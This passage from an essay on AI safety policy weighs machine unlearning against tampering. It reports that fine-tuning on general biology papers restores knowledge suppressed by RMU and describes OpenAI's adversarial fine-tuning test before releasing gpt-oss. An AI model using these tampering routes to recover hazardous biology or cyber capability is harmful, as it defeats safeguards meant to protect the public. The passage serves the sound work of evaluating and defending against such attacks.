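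A company can also give the public the unlearned model and let approved virologists and security professionals use the original, as Li, Pan and colleagues suggest. This reduces the harm that unlearning does to legitimate research, but the company has to check who its users are and guard a second model that still contains the hazardous knowledge.

A fine-tuning service needs a higher standard. The company can inspect its customers' training data, but a few general biology papers would look harmless, and fine-tuning on papers like these restored almost everything RMU had suppressed. Li, Pan and colleagues propose unlearning the hazardous knowledge again after the customer has finished fine-tuning. That seems sensible, though it adds work for every customer and may damage what the customer paid to teach the model. The company should at least repeat its tests on the fine-tuned model.

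If the developer releases the weights, nobody can inspect the attacker's training data, withdraw the copies or repair the model when a better attack appears. RMU and similar methods offer very little protection in this case, because someone with modest skills and equipment could undo them in a few training steps. Filtering hazardous material out of the data before training is the best-supported option for an open-weight model, but the developer still has to assume that a well-equipped group could teach the model that knowledge.

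### Tests before an open release

The obvious way to test an open model is to attack it as an adversary would before release, but developers haven't always done so. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks, although anyone could fine-tune those models after release.

OpenAI ran such a test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using web browsing for the biology tasks and hacking exercises for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI hosted at the time and rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The fine-tuned model may have been slightly better at biology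 than other open models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release gpt-oss.

This test measures how dangerous the model could become rather than whether the developer removed anything. That measure is more useful for a release decision because it also covers knowledge that an attacker adds. A model might pass because its developer filtered the data well or because it isn't very capable.

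The test's reliability depends on the skill of the people who run it. A developer's staff may know the model better than any attacker, but attackers have years after the developer's decision to improve their methods. A comparison with existing open models can also be too lenient. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass while the total risk rises a great deal.

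### How high the bar should be

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that unlearning alone can prevent misuse. Much hazardous knowledge also has good uses, and a model can combine harmless facts into something harmful. Removing every fact that might contribute to harm would damage medicine and security research. They also warn that unlearning may interfere with other safety measures. For instance, a model that knows nothing about a pathogen may not recognise that a question about it is dangerous.

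Unlearning does not currently give any developer an adequate defence by the standard of true forgetting that Shankar and colleagues set. A developer who relies on it may even be worse off, if they take a low WMDP score as a reason to release a model they would otherwise have kept private.

The opposing argument is that a defence can be worth having even if it isn't permanent. Li, Pan and colleagues present unlearning as one measure among several, alongside controlled access and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Many people who might misuse a chatbot have little skill or patience. If recovering the knowledge takes a week of expert work instead of a minute of typing, some will give up and others will make mistakes that expose them. Deeb and Roger accept a version of this argument.

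This argument is much stronger for hosted models than for released ones. Suppose undoing the unlearning takes a week of skilled work. Each attacker on a hosted model has to find a way around the unlearning, and the company can block it once it notices. But the first person to restore a released model can publish the weights, and then nobody else has to repeat the work. An open release should therefore be judged by how much effort recovery takes for the most capable person willing to share the result.

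Even then, delay has some value because it gives hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare. But *TamperBench* puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the delay from protecting one model may be short if another developer releases a comparable unprotected model.

Barez and colleagues are right that unlearning isn't enough on its own, but a partial defence can still be useful. A hosting company can reasonably use a method that makes attacks harder, provided that it has tested the method by tampering with the model and keeps its other safeguards. For released weights, the methods that developers apply after training don't yet make attacks hard enough to justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without them.
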